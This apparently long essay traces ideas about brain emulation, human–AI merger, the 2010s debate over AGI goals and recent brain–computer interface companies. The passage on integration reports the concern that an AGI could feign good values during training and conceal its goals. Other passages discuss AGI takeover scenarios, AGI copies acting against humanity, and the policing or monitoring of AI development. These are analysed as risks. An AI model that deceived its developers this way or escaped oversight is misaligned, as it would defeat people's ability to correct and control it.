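In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued that emulation being safer would not justify speeding up the research. Even if the best outcome was for emulation to arrive as soon as possible, he wrote, research towards it might produce "neuromorphic" AI instead. Such AI imitates some aspects of how the brain's cortex is organised but does not reproduce neurons faithfully enough to be an emulation.

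An emulation works only if nearly every part of it is right, whereas someone building AI can use any part that helps. Someone trying to copy a bird might discover how wings work long before they could copy the whole bird. Sandberg and Bostrom wrote in 2008 that emulation research could help AI if it revealed learning rules that a computer could run efficiently. The resulting AI might learn much as a brain does, but it would lack the main attraction of an upload, which is having a particular person's memories and values.

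*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a more recent essay, strengthens the argument. It accepts that a finished human emulation would be extremely useful, because it would be a powerful mind with mostly human values. But it argues that solving between 5 and 95 per cent of the problems would be bad, since AI developers would use the partial results before anyone finished an emulation. A single secret project might avoid this, but the essay argues that it is implausible that such a project could finish without leaks.

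The same essay warns against using machine learning to fill the gaps in what neuroscientists know. If researchers can't work out how neurons change over several hours and instead train the model until it performs well, the result might behave exactly like a person for 30 seconds and then slowly diverge, because it learns by rules that no human brain uses. Finding a learning rule that works is much easier than finding the one people have. This is a strong reason to avoid the shortcut if the goal of copying a brain is to keep human values, but not if the goal is only a capable machine.

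One reply to the essay mostly agrees with it but defends mapping the wiring of whole brains. This exception seems sensible, because a map of one person's connections records what that person has learned, which an emulation needs but an AI developer can largely do without. The general rules by which brains learn would be useful to both.

By 2026 AI had advanced a long way without emulating a brain. The leading systems are artificial neural networks that developers trained on enormous amounts of text and other data. Their units loosely resemble neurons, but nobody built the networks by scanning a brain. In the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, Maximilian Schons, a doctor who led a 2025 review of brain emulation, says that language models are brain simulators in a sense, because they replicate some human behaviour, but that they process information with a different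 architecture.

Hanson was right that people might obtain a very capable program without understanding how it works. They did so by training it, which he had not considered when he contrasted copying a brain with writing software by hand. His essay looks wrong about the order of events, but its economics could still be sound because it was about what would follow *if* uploads came first.

Bostrom's warning has been tested less, because emulation research never came close enough to success to produce the by-product he feared. So far, AI has helped emulation research more than emulation research has helped AI. AI now traces neurons through stacks of microscope images, which used to take people years, and this speeds up neuroscience as the roadmap had predicted it might.

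### A wiring map and a working brain

News about brain emulation is often about connectomes, which are maps of which neurons connect to which. An emulation needs much more than a connectome. The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists published a map of their connections in 1986. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom saw no obstacle to attempting to emulate an invertebrate. Yet Schons reports in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* that critics can still complain of "no convincing digital worm".

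Size does not make a model an emulation either. The roadmap describes a simulation that Eugene Izhikevich ran in 2005 with 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁵ synapses, about as many as a human brain has. Simulating one second of activity took 50 days. The computer could not store all the connections, so the program generated them as needed, and the result was not a model of any actual person's brain.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference between imitation and emulation with a language model trained on a person's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but if you ask it about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it will probably invent a plausible answer. An emulation would reproduce the processes in the brain that wrote the diary, so it would find the memory or report that it had none.

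Their report covers five species. The table gives the position for four of them.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Best models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | About ten complete maps | Basic movement in a simulated body |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 | Complete maps of a female brain and of a male brain and nerve cord | Predictions of how circuits for feeding and grooming respond |
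| Mouse | 70 million | 1 cubic millimetre of visual cortex, 0.2% of the brain | Detailed models of small pieces of cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | 1 cubic millimetre of cortex, less than a millionth of the brain | Tests of computer capacity with very simple neurons |

The fifth species is the zebrafish. Researchers have imaged the whole brain of its larva several times and were still checking the maps in 2025.

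Brain emulation research has had its greatest success with the fruit fly. Teams led by Sven Dorkenwald and Philipp Schlegel published the wiring map of the female brain in 2024, and Stuart Berg's team published that of the male nervous system in 2025. Models built on these maps can predict what many neurons will do when others fire, so wiring alone reveals quite a lot. But the maps do not include every value a model needs. In another prominent fly model from 2024, Janne Lappalainen's team set the missing values by training the network to perform a task. Critics of emulation research worry about this kind of gap-filling.

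The cubic millimetre of mouse cortex holds about 120,000 neurons, nearly as many as a whole fly brain, and software has detected 523 million synapses in it. People have checked only a small fraction of the neurons. In the human sample, they had fully checked 104 of about 16,000 neurons.

Even a perfect map would leave out most of the chemistry. Electron microscopes show the shape of a synapse but can't distinguish its receptor proteins, so they can't show how it will respond to a signal. Newer methods swell the tissue in a gel until an ordinary light microscope can resolve the synapses, and technicians can then identify particular proteins by staining them. These methods are promising, but nobody knows how many kinds of molecule an emulation would need to include.

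Researchers could make up for some of this by recording the activity of living neurons. But Zanichelli and colleagues found that nobody had recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once with each cell distinct. The best figures were about half for the worm and 80 per cent for the zebrafish larva. In mice the record was around a million neurons, or roughly 1 per cent of the brain. They expect recordings of whole mammalian brains to remain extremely difficult, because light and electrodes can reach only a limited depth in living tissue. They propose to learn how structure determines function in small animals, then apply the rules to mammals from scans alone. Their plan for human emulation therefore depends on those rules also holding in mammals.

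Learning is even harder to capture. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026), an essay by a sceptic, distinguishes how neurons respond from moment to moment, which biologists understand fairly well, from how synapses change over hours and days. Most existing models leave out these slower changes, so they can't form lasting memories. For example, BAAIWorm, the leading worm model, can wriggle but can't learn. To measure the slower changes, researchers would have to observe the same synapses repeatedly in a living brain, but the microscopes that show synapses in enough detail work only on dead brains.

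This gap matters for the claim that uploads would keep human values. Antidepressants, hormones and lack of sleep affect how people learn and feel, partly by changing what happens inside cells. The essay suggests that an emulation with slightly wrong learning rules might resemble someone who has taken a drug for years, recognisably the same person but with altered moods and habits. Such an upload could convince its friends at first and have a different personality a few months later, even if nobody had edited it.

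### The price of a mouse and a person

In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom expected computing power and money for large scanning facilities to be the main limits on emulation. Computing power now looks like a less serious limit. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse brain with simplified neurons would take about 10¹⁴ calculations a second, which a single advanced graphics chip can perform, but also several times the memory of such a chip. The State of Brain Emulation Report's *Press & Media* page lists as a key finding that the bottleneck is data, "not hardware or algorithms".

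The data would be expensive. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, describes a 2023 report by the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, which estimated that mapping all the wiring of a mouse brain would require running twenty electron microscopes for about five years. Imaging would cost $200–300 million, and paying people to correct the tracing would cost another $7–21 billion. According to the 2025 report, better software has since reduced the cost of correction to about that of imaging.

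The cost per neuron has also fallen over the longer term, from about $16,500 in today's money for the 1986 worm map to about $100 for recent zebrafish projects. At $100 per neuron, mapping a mouse's 70 million neurons would cost $7 billion, and mapping a person's 86 billion would cost $8.6 trillion.

Schons has offered an optimistic forecast for complete emulations, which require more than a map of the brain. He thinks that if researchers first emulate an animal with fewer than a million neurons, a convincing mouse emulation could follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He warns that the costs could easily be ten times higher, and that the mouse could take ten years longer and the human 20 to 50 years longer, which could delay human emulation to as late as the 2090s. Even if a $50 billion budget were spent entirely on mapping, it would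 allow less than 60 cents per human neuron. The cost of mapping a neuron would have to fall about 170-fold from $100, roughly as much as it fell between the worm and the zebrafish.

The first step, emulating a small animal's brain, looks much more achievable. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance*, a summary of the report, says that emulations of flies, bees or small fish could arrive within the decade, for a few hundred million dollars at most. But a human brain has about a million times as many neurons as a fly's and 30 million times the volume, so researchers would mainly learn from a working fly emulation which details they have to scan in larger brains.

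The sceptic's essay estimates that scanning a human brain with today's electron microscopes would take about 190,000 microscope-years and cost around $100 billion. The gel method, combined with faster microscopes that exist but cannot yet resolve enough detail, might reduce this to 16,000 microscope-years and $4 billion. These figures are rough, and the essay's author says that an AI model wrote most of the appendices containing the calculations. Still, the figures suggest that a rich country could afford to scan a human brain if it knew what to look for.

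Running the upload would cost more than many uploaders have supposed. The essay estimates that a mind running at most five times as fast as a person would need 10,000 to 40,000 of the chips that AI companies used in the early 2020s, at $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. Each hour the upload experiences would then cost at least $4,000 to $16,000, so Hanson's contract lawyer could not undercut human lawyers. Cheaper chips would eventually solve this problem, since seven halvings in price would remove a hundredfold disadvantage. But they would make AI cheaper too, and the essay expects AI designed for a job to stay far cheaper than an emulated brain.

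### If AI comes first

The essay forecasts AGI within twenty years of 2026, probably within five to ten, with almost no overlap with the dates forecast for human brain emulation. Schons's optimistic date for emulation is a little over twenty years away, and the essay notes that such forecasts generally refer to a brain that runs for a few seconds, not a particular person who goes on living. Spending on the scale of the AI industry might bring emulation forward considerably, but nobody was spending that much on it.

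Uploading could still happen after AI arrives, as in the later of the two routes to integration that Chalmers described. A superintelligence could do the tracing and much of the theory almost immediately, but it would still have to wait for cultured neurons to mature, chemicals to soak into tissue and microscopes to scan a whole brain. The essay estimates 3 to 12 months to learn the rules by which neurons change, 2 to 4 months to test the method on mice, and 2 to 4 months to scan a person. Most of these steps have to happen in order, so the first upload would come roughly 7 to 20 months after the AI.

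The Foresight Institute's *Advancing Safe AI* expresses hope that emulation could teach us enough about human nature to align AI with it. The sceptic's essay replies that researchers could learn most of this more cheaply by studying living people and language models. In any case, they would need to learn it before the AI was built.

Seven months is probably too late to matter in a hard takeoff, though in a soft one people might well become uploads while they still had some influence over events. But on this timetable the AI would do most of the work of building the scanners, interpreting the images and deciding which differences between a person and their copy were small enough to ignore, so people would have to trust its goals before they could join it.

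## 2010–2015: The merger argument in the dispute over machine goals

In the early 2010s, people on both sides of the argument about machine goals accepted that humans could merge with machines. Luke Muehlhauser ran the Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky had helped to found and which studied how to make AGI safe. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012) opens with a list of points on which Muehlhauser and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel agreed, including that "Humans can be enhanced by merging with technology." They disagreed about whether an AGI built in the ordinary way would probably kill everyone. Goertzel thought it wouldn't. He also hoped to merge with machines himself, but in his writings from 2010 to 2015 he mostly gave other reasons for his confidence.

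### Goertzel and the "Scary Idea"

The Singularity Institute had helped to fund OpenCog, Goertzel's open-source AGI project, and for a time he held the title of Director of Research there. In October 2010 he wrote the essay *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea*, which the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies also published on its website. The title refers to the idea that anyone who builds advanced AGI without a provably safe design will very probably cause human extinction.

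He complained that he could not find the argument for this written down anywhere, so he reconstructed it from four premises:

- A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not care about people.
- Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values could quickly lose its respect for them.
- Once an AGI reached a certain level of intelligence, a hard takeoff would be fairly likely, and people would have little hope of stopping it.
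- A hard takeoff that began from an unproven design would very probably produce a system that did not respect people's right to exist.

Goertzel found the first premise reasonably plausible and doubted the others. Human values had changed a great deal over history, which he took as a sign that they were robust. He thought a hard takeoff was possible, but very unlikely before some AGI had obviously matched a highly intelligent person, and he expected progress to that level to be fairly gradual. He had no strong opinion on how a takeoff from an apparently friendly AGI would end. He wanted researchers to learn more by building artificial toddlers and robot maids and running experiments on their ethics. He also doubted that anyone could prove an AGI safe, because the proof would depend on today's physics and on an exact definition of "friendly" that nobody had.

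None of these replies depends on merger, which Goertzel mentions only in passing in his 2010 essay. He would like to become "a transhuman superbeing", and he wants everyone else to be free to do so or to stay as they are. He also thinks that after people have created advanced AGI and "linked our brains with it collectively", most of our present ideas, including friendly AI, will seem ridiculous. In that remark the AGI comes before the linking, so people would have to live through its arrival as separate beings.

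### Global brains and better genes

Francis Heylighen, a cybernetics researcher in Brussels, argued in *Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012), a reply to Chalmers's paper on the Singularity, that intelligence could not arise in a closed system, like a brain in a vat, because it depends on a rich exchange with the outside world through the senses and movement. He thought superhuman intelligence could emerge only in a network of people, computers and other technologies, which he called the "global brain". Sotala and Yampolskiy report that he also held that social systems of many minds always outmatch individual ones. If he was right, nobody could build a separate superintelligence, and the merger forecast would come true without implants.

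Heylighen's argument shows at most that an intelligent system needs contact with the world, not that people have to be part of the system. A robot has that contact through its sensors and motors, and a program can have it through an internet connection. Sotala and Yampolskiy answered the point about groups similarly. An AGI could run in many places at once, and copies of it that communicated perfectly would be a group in their own right. If those copies came to make up most of the global brain, they could take actions that the rest of it opposed. Such an AGI wouldn't have to be superintelligent. One that thought only twice as fast as any person could beat people at timed intellectual tasks, and it could copy itself.

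Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, made a more modest proposal as their fifth suggestion, which was to link AGI tightly to the global brain. An AGI could control characters in online virtual worlds, where many people at once would teach it ethics by reacting to what it did. The AGI might give more weight to people whom others liked to deal with. Software could also gather a consensus about human values from social media, Wikipedia and direct questions, and developers could use the result to set the AGI's top-level goals.

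The suggestions before and after this one support it. The first is that an AGI should consult people while it improves itself, because it is more likely to go wrong in isolation. The second is that people with opposed views should work out shared values through long, moderated exchanges, much as South Africans on different sides explored possible futures together while apartheid was ending. The remaining suggestions include giving the AGI stable goals and starting serious work early, while slow computers still limit progress.

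Goertzel and Pitt describe educating a separate machine, which learns from millions of people without their minds becoming part of it. They reject Heylighen's forecast because they expect self-improving AGI eventually to become vastly more intelligent than "any system possessing humans as a significant component". They mention fusing with AGI only as something to consider if de Garis is right that friendly AI is practically impossible. People would then have to avoid building AGI or fuse with it before it got too far ahead.

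The philosopher David Pearce forecast that superintelligences would be our own genetically enhanced descendants. In "The Biointelligence Explosion" (2012), he expected people to use narrow AI, which handles only particular tasks, to find improvements to the human genome. The enhanced people would be better at finding further improvements, and so on. Others had predicted the same runaway process for machines that improve their own program code.

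The main difficulty, which Hawking raised in 2001, is that engineered children would take about 18 years to grow up. Three rounds of improvement would take more than fifty years, whereas a program might test a revised version of itself in an afternoon. Editing the genes of adults would be quicker but would still leave them with biological brains. Pearce's forecast also depends on AI remaining a tool for all that time, and better genes would not keep it one.

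### Goertzel's reply to Bostrom

In 2010 Goertzel named Bostrom, Hanson and Kurzweil among the thinkers who did not accept the scary idea. Five years later he decided that Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* presented that idea more rigorously than anyone at the institute had. In a long review with the same main title as the book, Goertzel (2015) accepted much of Bostrom's picture. He agreed that self-improving machines were a very likely route to superintelligence, and that an AGI that started with human-friendly goals and modified itself freely would probably end up with different ones. He did not agree that this would probably mean the end of the human race.

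His main complaint was that Bostrom moved too easily from what is possible to what is likely. The laws of thermodynamics allow your head to reassemble itself into a robotic three-headed chicken, he wrote, but nobody spends much time worrying about it. He thought the orthogonality thesis might likewise be true in principle but of little use for predicting the minds people will really build. People will design, teach and work with those minds, so they will not be random samples from all possible minds. He compared instrumental convergence to a dog's assumption that every future super-dog will mostly want meat, sex and a run in the fields.

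Goertzel also borrowed the idea of "open-ended intelligence" from David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas of the Global Brain Institute in Brussels. In their view, goals are only a rough description of what an intelligent system does, and the system keeps revising them as it develops. A growing child, for example, develops new interests as well as getting better at pursuing those it had at two. Goertzel therefore thought that a superintelligence whose only goal was always to make paperclips would be very strange and extremely unlikely to come about.

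This resembles the merger advocate's comparison with mammals, since both predict what a mind will be like from its origins. But merger advocates are talking about minds that began as people, while Goertzel is talking about AGI that people have raised, so his argument could succeed even if nobody merged with a machine.

Merger plays a small part in his review. He says that he frames the future in a way fairly close to Kurzweil's denial that it will be "us versus them". He also discusses de Garis's argument that a hybrid must either hold back its machine part or become almost entirely machine. He admits that de Garis has a point, but replies that humans have not made ants or bacteria obsolete, and that hybrids might help to shape the first superintelligence. Ants are a poor example for a merger advocate, however, because they live alongside us without being part of us, and we destroy their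 nests when we want to build on the land.

His better argument is that people are not simple maximisers, so if they gradually become the machines, there is no particular reason to expect the machines to have a single fixed goal. That is a fair reply to the paperclip example. But it is harder to rely on because he also expected the gap between human-level AI and the Singularity to be significantly shorter than the 16 years Kurzweil allowed, which leaves less time for people to change gradually.

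Goertzel also argued that in a struggle between powerful AGIs, those willing to create successors quite unlike themselves would beat those that insisted on continuity. People who merge because they want to go on being themselves would therefore be on the losing side. Goertzel thought such a simple struggle was unlikely, so this would matter only if he was wrong. He said he would like people to upload themselves and combine with machines so that advanced AGIs would be closely connected with us, but added that "this route also provides no guarantees".

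### One or two billion hands

By the end of 2014 the warnings had reached a much larger audience. The businessman Elon Musk had compared building AI to summoning a demon, and Hawking, who in 2001 had wanted to link brains to computers, told the BBC that AI could end mankind. Kurzweil answered both men in *Time* that December.

He wrote that AI was already "in 1 billion or 2 billion hands", meaning ordinary people with smartphones, whereas films show one or two groups fighting for control of "the AI", or the AI fighting everyone. He expected AI to enhance almost everyone's mental abilities within a decade. He cited the guidelines for recombinant DNA research that biologists drew up at Asilomar, California, in 1975 as a model for keeping it safe. But he thought the most important task was to improve government and social institutions, since we were "already a human machine civilization".

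Kurzweil's 2005 argument had depended on AI being inside our bodies and brains, but in *Time* he hardly relied on implants. He pointed to phones instead, and treated the merger as something that had already happened. This makes his claim easier to believe, but it removes the reason for thinking that a merged AI would share our values. A machine that did part of your thinking might inherit some of your aims, but a phone need not, and the program that answers your questions may be running in a company's data centre.

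The number of hands AI is in measures how many people use it, not how many control it. Wide use gives some protection against a single group keeping a powerful AI to itself and dominating everyone else. It helps much less if the danger comes from the AI's own goals, because two billion copies of a program would all share its bad goal. Kurzweil's appeal to guidelines and institutions is sensible, but Hawking and Musk could have agreed with it, since people write safety guidelines for things they think might be dangerous.

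### What integration requires

Sotala and Yampolskiy published their survey online in the same month. They group Kurzweil's earlier advice to foster good values with other proposals to integrate AI with society. One of these came from Hanson, who thought people should worry less about what AIs want and more about whether they will obey the law and respect property. If AIs did both, people could live on their savings, as pensioners do, even after their work had lost its value.

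The survey concluded that these proposals need a soft takeoff. If a small group of AGIs could take control of the world within a few years or less, gradual integration would not have time to work.

A soft takeoff would not be enough, however, because some AGIs might never adopt the values around them. Society has not found a reliable way to instil values even in humans. Some researchers think that therapy makes psychopathic criminals more dangerous, since they use their improved social skills to manipulate people. An AGI might similarly pretend to have good values throughout its upbringing, and hide its goals much better than a person could. Kurzweil expected close contact to make AI more like us, but an AGI might understand human psychology so well that it changed our values more than we changed its.

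Belonging to an economy is not much protection either. Sotala and Yampolskiy borrow the economist Gregory Clark's example of working horses in Britain. In 1901, 3.25 million of them ploughed fields, pulled wagons and carried soldiers, so they were thoroughly integrated with human society. By 1924, after the internal combustion engine arrived, there were fewer than two million. The others could have kept their jobs at a low enough wage, but that wage would not have paid for their feed.

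Society would therefore have to restrain the AGIs that didn't adopt its values. Even in a soft takeoff, AGIs would eventually become too powerful for unaided people or narrow AI to restrain, so the enforcers would have to include AGIs with reliably good values. But anyone who knew how to build such AGIs would already have solved the problem that integration was meant to solve. Sotala and Yampolskiy concluded that it was better to work on safe AGI directly, because the right design could turn out well even in a hard takeoff.

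They allowed for merger in a footnote, noting that people might use technology to stay competitive with AGIs and so keep them from gaining too much power. If enhanced people could restrain AGIs, nobody would have to build a safe AGI first to do it. They also thought that uploads, if developed before AGI, would find it easier to control the new machines, at least for a while.

### One separate AI is enough

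Sotala and Yampolskiy write that to avoid a catastrophe, someone has to make sure that nearly all AGIs are safe, or that the others can't do much harm. They call it a "frequently forgotten point" that safety in only some AGIs is not enough. The same is true of merger. A single dangerous separate machine would be enough to prove the people who warn about AI right, so anyone who dismisses the warning because of merger has to show that there will be no such machines, or none that matters.

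Many people would have reasons to build a separate AI. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard warned in *Education Role for Global Brain Group*, a slide on his website, that companies and governments would have motives to build machines with selfish values. A company might want a machine that makes money, and a government might want one that wins wars. Neither would have much reason to include a human brain if it made the machine slower. Merging would not remove these motives, and people enhanced with machine intelligence would presumably be better at building separate AIs than we are.

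The chance that someone builds a dangerous separate AI grows with the number of groups able to build one. If each group has a 1 per cent chance of doing so in a given decade, and the groups act independently, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, where *n* is the number of groups.

| Groups able to build one | Chance that at least one does |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
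| 1,000 | 99.996% |

To keep the total at 1 per cent with 100 groups, each group's chance would have to be about 0.01 per cent. These figures are only illustrative, because real groups would copy one another's precautions and mistakes and so would not be independent. Still, they show a problem with Kurzweil's reassurance. Giving more people access to AI makes it harder for one owner to dominate, but it may also increase the number of people who could build something dangerous. If only one in a million of two billion smartphone owners could build an AGI, that would still be 2,000 people.

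A single separate AI would disprove the strict forecast that nobody will build one, but whether it could cause a disaster depends on how capable everyone else is. In a world of very capable merged people, a lone AI of moderate ability might be no more dangerous than a lone criminal. Merger advocates can therefore drop the strict forecast and argue that a merged civilization could police anyone who tried to build a separate AI.

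### Policing the builders

Several writers had suggested that AGIs could police one another. According to Goertzel and Pitt, Omohundro argued in 2009 that in a society of roughly equal AGIs with similar ethics, the others could correct any member that went wrong. A merger advocate can replace the AGIs in this society with enhanced people, who would be far more capable than today's police and would have a personal interest in human survival. If they also kept their human values, this version would avoid the objection that enforcement requires safe AGI to begin with.

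The police would have to be ready before the first dangerous AI was, and brain emulation seems unlikely to arrive in time. Hybrid officers' biological brains would also make them too slow to direct a fight against a pure AI while it was going on. They would have to hand the job to automatic systems, which would themselves need to be safe.

Even a society made up entirely of AGIs might not react quickly enough to stop a hard takeoff. Goertzel and Pitt admit that it would give no protection against a member that went through a hard takeoff and changed its ethics at the same time. They hope that such a member would have trouble taking control of enough of the others' computers, just as one attacker has trouble taking over a large network such as Bitcoin's. Sotala and Yampolskiy point out that a takeoff is "hard" only in relation to whoever is trying to stop it. A network of AGIs a hundred times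 as intelligent as humanity could react to much faster events than we can, but a still more sophisticated AI might overcome it.

A more promising plan is to close down the laboratory before it builds a superintelligence, so that the police would not have to outthink one. But they would have to find the laboratory. Goertzel and Pitt thought that monitoring AGI development would be "next to impossible" after an "AGI Sputnik", an achievement that made human-level AGI look obviously within reach. Nuclear tests have physical effects that other countries can detect from a distance, but developing a program need not have any such effects. It is also hard to say what inspectors should look for. A dozen AGI experts had recently held a workshop to devise tests of progress towards AGI, and they came to no definite conclusions.

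Sotala and Yampolskiy were somewhat more hopeful. They noted that advanced research tends to need major investment, which even fairly modest surveillance might detect. They also cited Shulman's suggestion that machine inspectors could have unlimited access to a country's secrets if they could report only treaty violations. But every country with the necessary skills would have to accept the inspectors, since one that refused could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

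If dangerous projects are large and easy to see, though, ordinary governments could police them, and the safety would come from regulation. If the projects are small and very fast, even police who have merged with machines may be too slow. Merger would add safety only against projects that are too well hidden for unenhanced people to find but slow enough for enhanced people to stop. There may be many such projects or hardly any, and neither the survey nor the review estimates the number.

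The police would also have to decide what counts as a separate AI. By de Garis's reasoning, a hybrid whose machine part does nearly all the thinking is hardly different from a machine. If the law banned separate AIs but allowed hybrids, someone could evade the ban by connecting an AI to the brain of a volunteer who contributed almost nothing. To prevent this, the police would have to limit how far people could enhance themselves.

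Goertzel and Pitt considered a police force of this stricter kind, which they called an "AGI Nanny". It would be an AGI of at least human intelligence, with great power to watch and police the world and no inclination to modify itself radically. It would forcibly prevent anyone from creating highly advanced AGI or radically enhancing the human brain until people understood AGI and its ethics well enough for it to allow both.

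## 2016–2026: Brain implants as a plan for keeping up with AI

In 2014 Musk warned about AI, and Kurzweil answered him. Two years later Musk founded Neuralink to carry out Kurzweil's idea, though he did not withdraw the warning. Neuralink makes implants that connect the brain to a computer. Musk thought that people would fall far behind AI even if it was friendly, and that a fast enough connection might let them keep up.

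### Musk, Altman and Kurzweil go into business

Musk explained his reasoning to the blogger Tim Urban, who published it in April 2017 in "Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future". He pictured the brain as having two layers, the limbic system, which handles emotions and drives, and the cortex, which does most of the thinking. He wanted AI to become "a tertiary layer that feels like it's part of you". Urban compared this to the way you say that you are hungry, rather than that your limbic system is. Likewise, if your AI solved a problem, you would feel that you had solved it.

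The pseudonymous essayist niplav, in *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, called Urban's account the most thorough case for brain–computer interfaces as a safety measure, but could not tell from it how the merging was supposed to work. The comparison with hunger also fails, because an AI might be an agent with its own goals and more intelligence than the cortex, which the limbic system is not. If the AI's suggestions felt like your own ideas, you would be less likely to notice when its aims differed from yours.

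Sam Altman, who co-founded OpenAI with Musk and others, wrote in a December 2017 blog essay called "The Merge" that the merger had already begun and could take many forms, from electrodes in the brain to a close friendship with a chatbot. He called it "probably our best-case scenario", because two species that both want to dominate the planet will come into conflict, and it would be better for people and AI to be one team. Otherwise, he thought, people might be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence, comparing them to the small program that starts a computer and is then no longer needed.

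Musk and Altman thought a separate AI was a real danger and proposed merger as the remedy, so they were not making the merger objection in its usual form. But Altman does not explain in his essay why connecting an AI to people would put it on their team.

In January 2026 Altman and five co-founders announced Merge Labs, which had raised $252 million from OpenAI and other investors. Gülen (2026), in *OpenAI secures largest stake in $250 million Merge Labs seed round*, put its value at $850 million. OpenAI wrote in *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) that brain–computer interfaces would give everyone a "natural, human-centered way" to interact with AI, and did not mention conflict between species. Alex Blania, another co-founder, said in Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take* that he had become convinced a brain–computer interface was as important as AGI itself, because it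 would make AGI meaningful to people. Bloomberg's *Altman's Merge Raises $252 Million to Link Brains and Computers* (2026) described a belief across Silicon Valley that people would be willing to augment their brains to take advantage of AI, and might even feel compelled to.

Merge Labs hopes to avoid putting electrodes into brain tissue. Electrodes detect only the neurons close to them, and even the most aggressive current devices reach just a few millimetres into the brain. Ultrasound can reach many centimetres, but it resolves details of about a tenth of a millimetre, which is too coarse to pick out single neurons. In the cubic millimetres of cortex that researchers have mapped, a cube that wide would hold about 16 neurons in a person and 120 in a mouse. The company therefore wants to give neurons proteins that make their activity easier to detect with ultrasound.

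The founders haven't disclosed how they would deliver the proteins, but Core Memory presumes they would use gene therapy. No existing gene therapy could spread widely enough through the brain, and making enough of it for one adult would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. The first devices might have to sit inside the skull, on the membrane around the brain. Blania expects the work to take many years.

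In September 2026, Kurzweil became an adviser to Subsense, a four-year-old company in Palo Alto. *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that users would inhale charged nanoparticles through the nose, and that magnetic coils in a cap would then control the particles in the brain to stimulate neurons or read their activity. Subsense had raised $27 million and was experimenting on mice. The cap it showed visitors was a non-working mock-up.

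In 2005 Kurzweil predicted that nanobots would start to extend people's intelligence in the 2020s. Subsense's particles are much simpler than those robots and still years away from being available to patients. Kurzweil has also changed his mind about phones, or at least his emphasis. In 2014 he pointed to a billion or two smartphones as evidence that AI was already in everyone's hands, but at Subsense he described phones as a barrier that slows our access to AI.

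### The bandwidth argument

Musk's case for implants is mostly about speed, or "bandwidth", the amount of information a connection can carry each second. It has five steps:

1. AI will become far more capable than unaided people, so people who want to keep any influence will have to work closely with it.
2. They already do much of their thinking with computers, but the connection is slow.
3. Output is the slow direction. A person can take in a whole picture at a glance but has to reply with two thumbs on a screen.
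4. An implant that read from the brain directly would bypass the thumbs and make output much faster.
5. Once the connection was fast enough, the person and the AI would work as one mind.

At a summit in Dubai in February 2017, Musk said computers could communicate at a trillion bits a second and a person typing on a phone at about ten. A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options. If he was right, a person typing on a phone communicates a hundred billion times more slowly than a computer can.

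The argument depends heavily on step 4, because bypassing the thumbs helps only if the brain has a lot more to send than the thumbs can type. A faster connection would not speed up communication if the limit is how quickly the brain produces one thought after another.

### Eleven bits a second

Neuralink's implant has 1,024 electrodes on 64 flexible threads, which a surgical robot sews into the part of the brain that controls movement. When the user intends to move a hand, the electrodes pick up the resulting signals and software turns them into cursor movements. Noland Arbaugh, who had been paralysed from the neck down since an accident in 2016, received the first implant in January 2024. Vance wrote in *The Merge*, a profile for LIFE magazine, that Arbaugh would have AI "fused right into his brain". This is misleading, because the implant reads his intentions to move and does none of his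 thinking.

By November 2026 more than 30 people had taken part in Neuralink's studies. That month the US Food and Drug Administration allowed the company to start a pivotal trial, a late-stage study that can support an application to sell a device. Silverman reported in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that people with ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses the body, might be eligible.

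Neuralink measures cursor control in bits per second. In a typical test, one square in a grid lights up and the participant must select it. A correct choice among *N* squares counts as about log₂ *N* bits, and mistakes reduce the score. With 900 squares, each correct choice counts as 9.8 bits, so someone who made one correct choice a second and no mistakes would score 9.8 bits a second.

In 2017 researchers at Stanford University set a record of 3.7 bits a second with an earlier implant. According to ElonX's *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?*, Arbaugh reached 9.51 in June 2024, although many of his threads had come loose and only about 15 per cent of the electrodes were active. In October 2026 Neuralink announced a new record of 11.32. Antipov (2026) explains in *Рекорд мозга. Neuralink заявила* that the company trained its software on more than 50,000 hours of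 recordings from participants' brains so that it could find patterns that stayed stable while individual neurons' signals drifted.

For comparison, able-bodied people using a mouse manage 8 to 10 bits a second, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026). A participant who could not use a mouse can now do slightly better than most people using one. This remarkable achievement gives little support to the bandwidth argument, however. In 2024 Musk predicted that Neuralink would exceed the world record "by orders of magnitude in the years to come" and mentioned a figure of 100, but the company's best score rose by only 19 per cent in more than two years.

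The number of electrodes does not seem to limit the speed. Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second 'successful' human Neuralink implant* shows that even the second participant had more than twice as many working electrodes as Arbaugh. If speed rose in proportion to electrodes, the record should have at least doubled.

A rival company's experiment suggests that implants can carry far more. Paradromics' *Think Fast* reports a rate of more than 200 bits a second, which the company measured by playing tones to sheep and identifying the tones from recordings of their brain activity. The experiment measured how much a device could learn about sounds entering a brain, whereas Musk wanted to increase how much people could deliberately send out.

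### Why people live at ten bits a second

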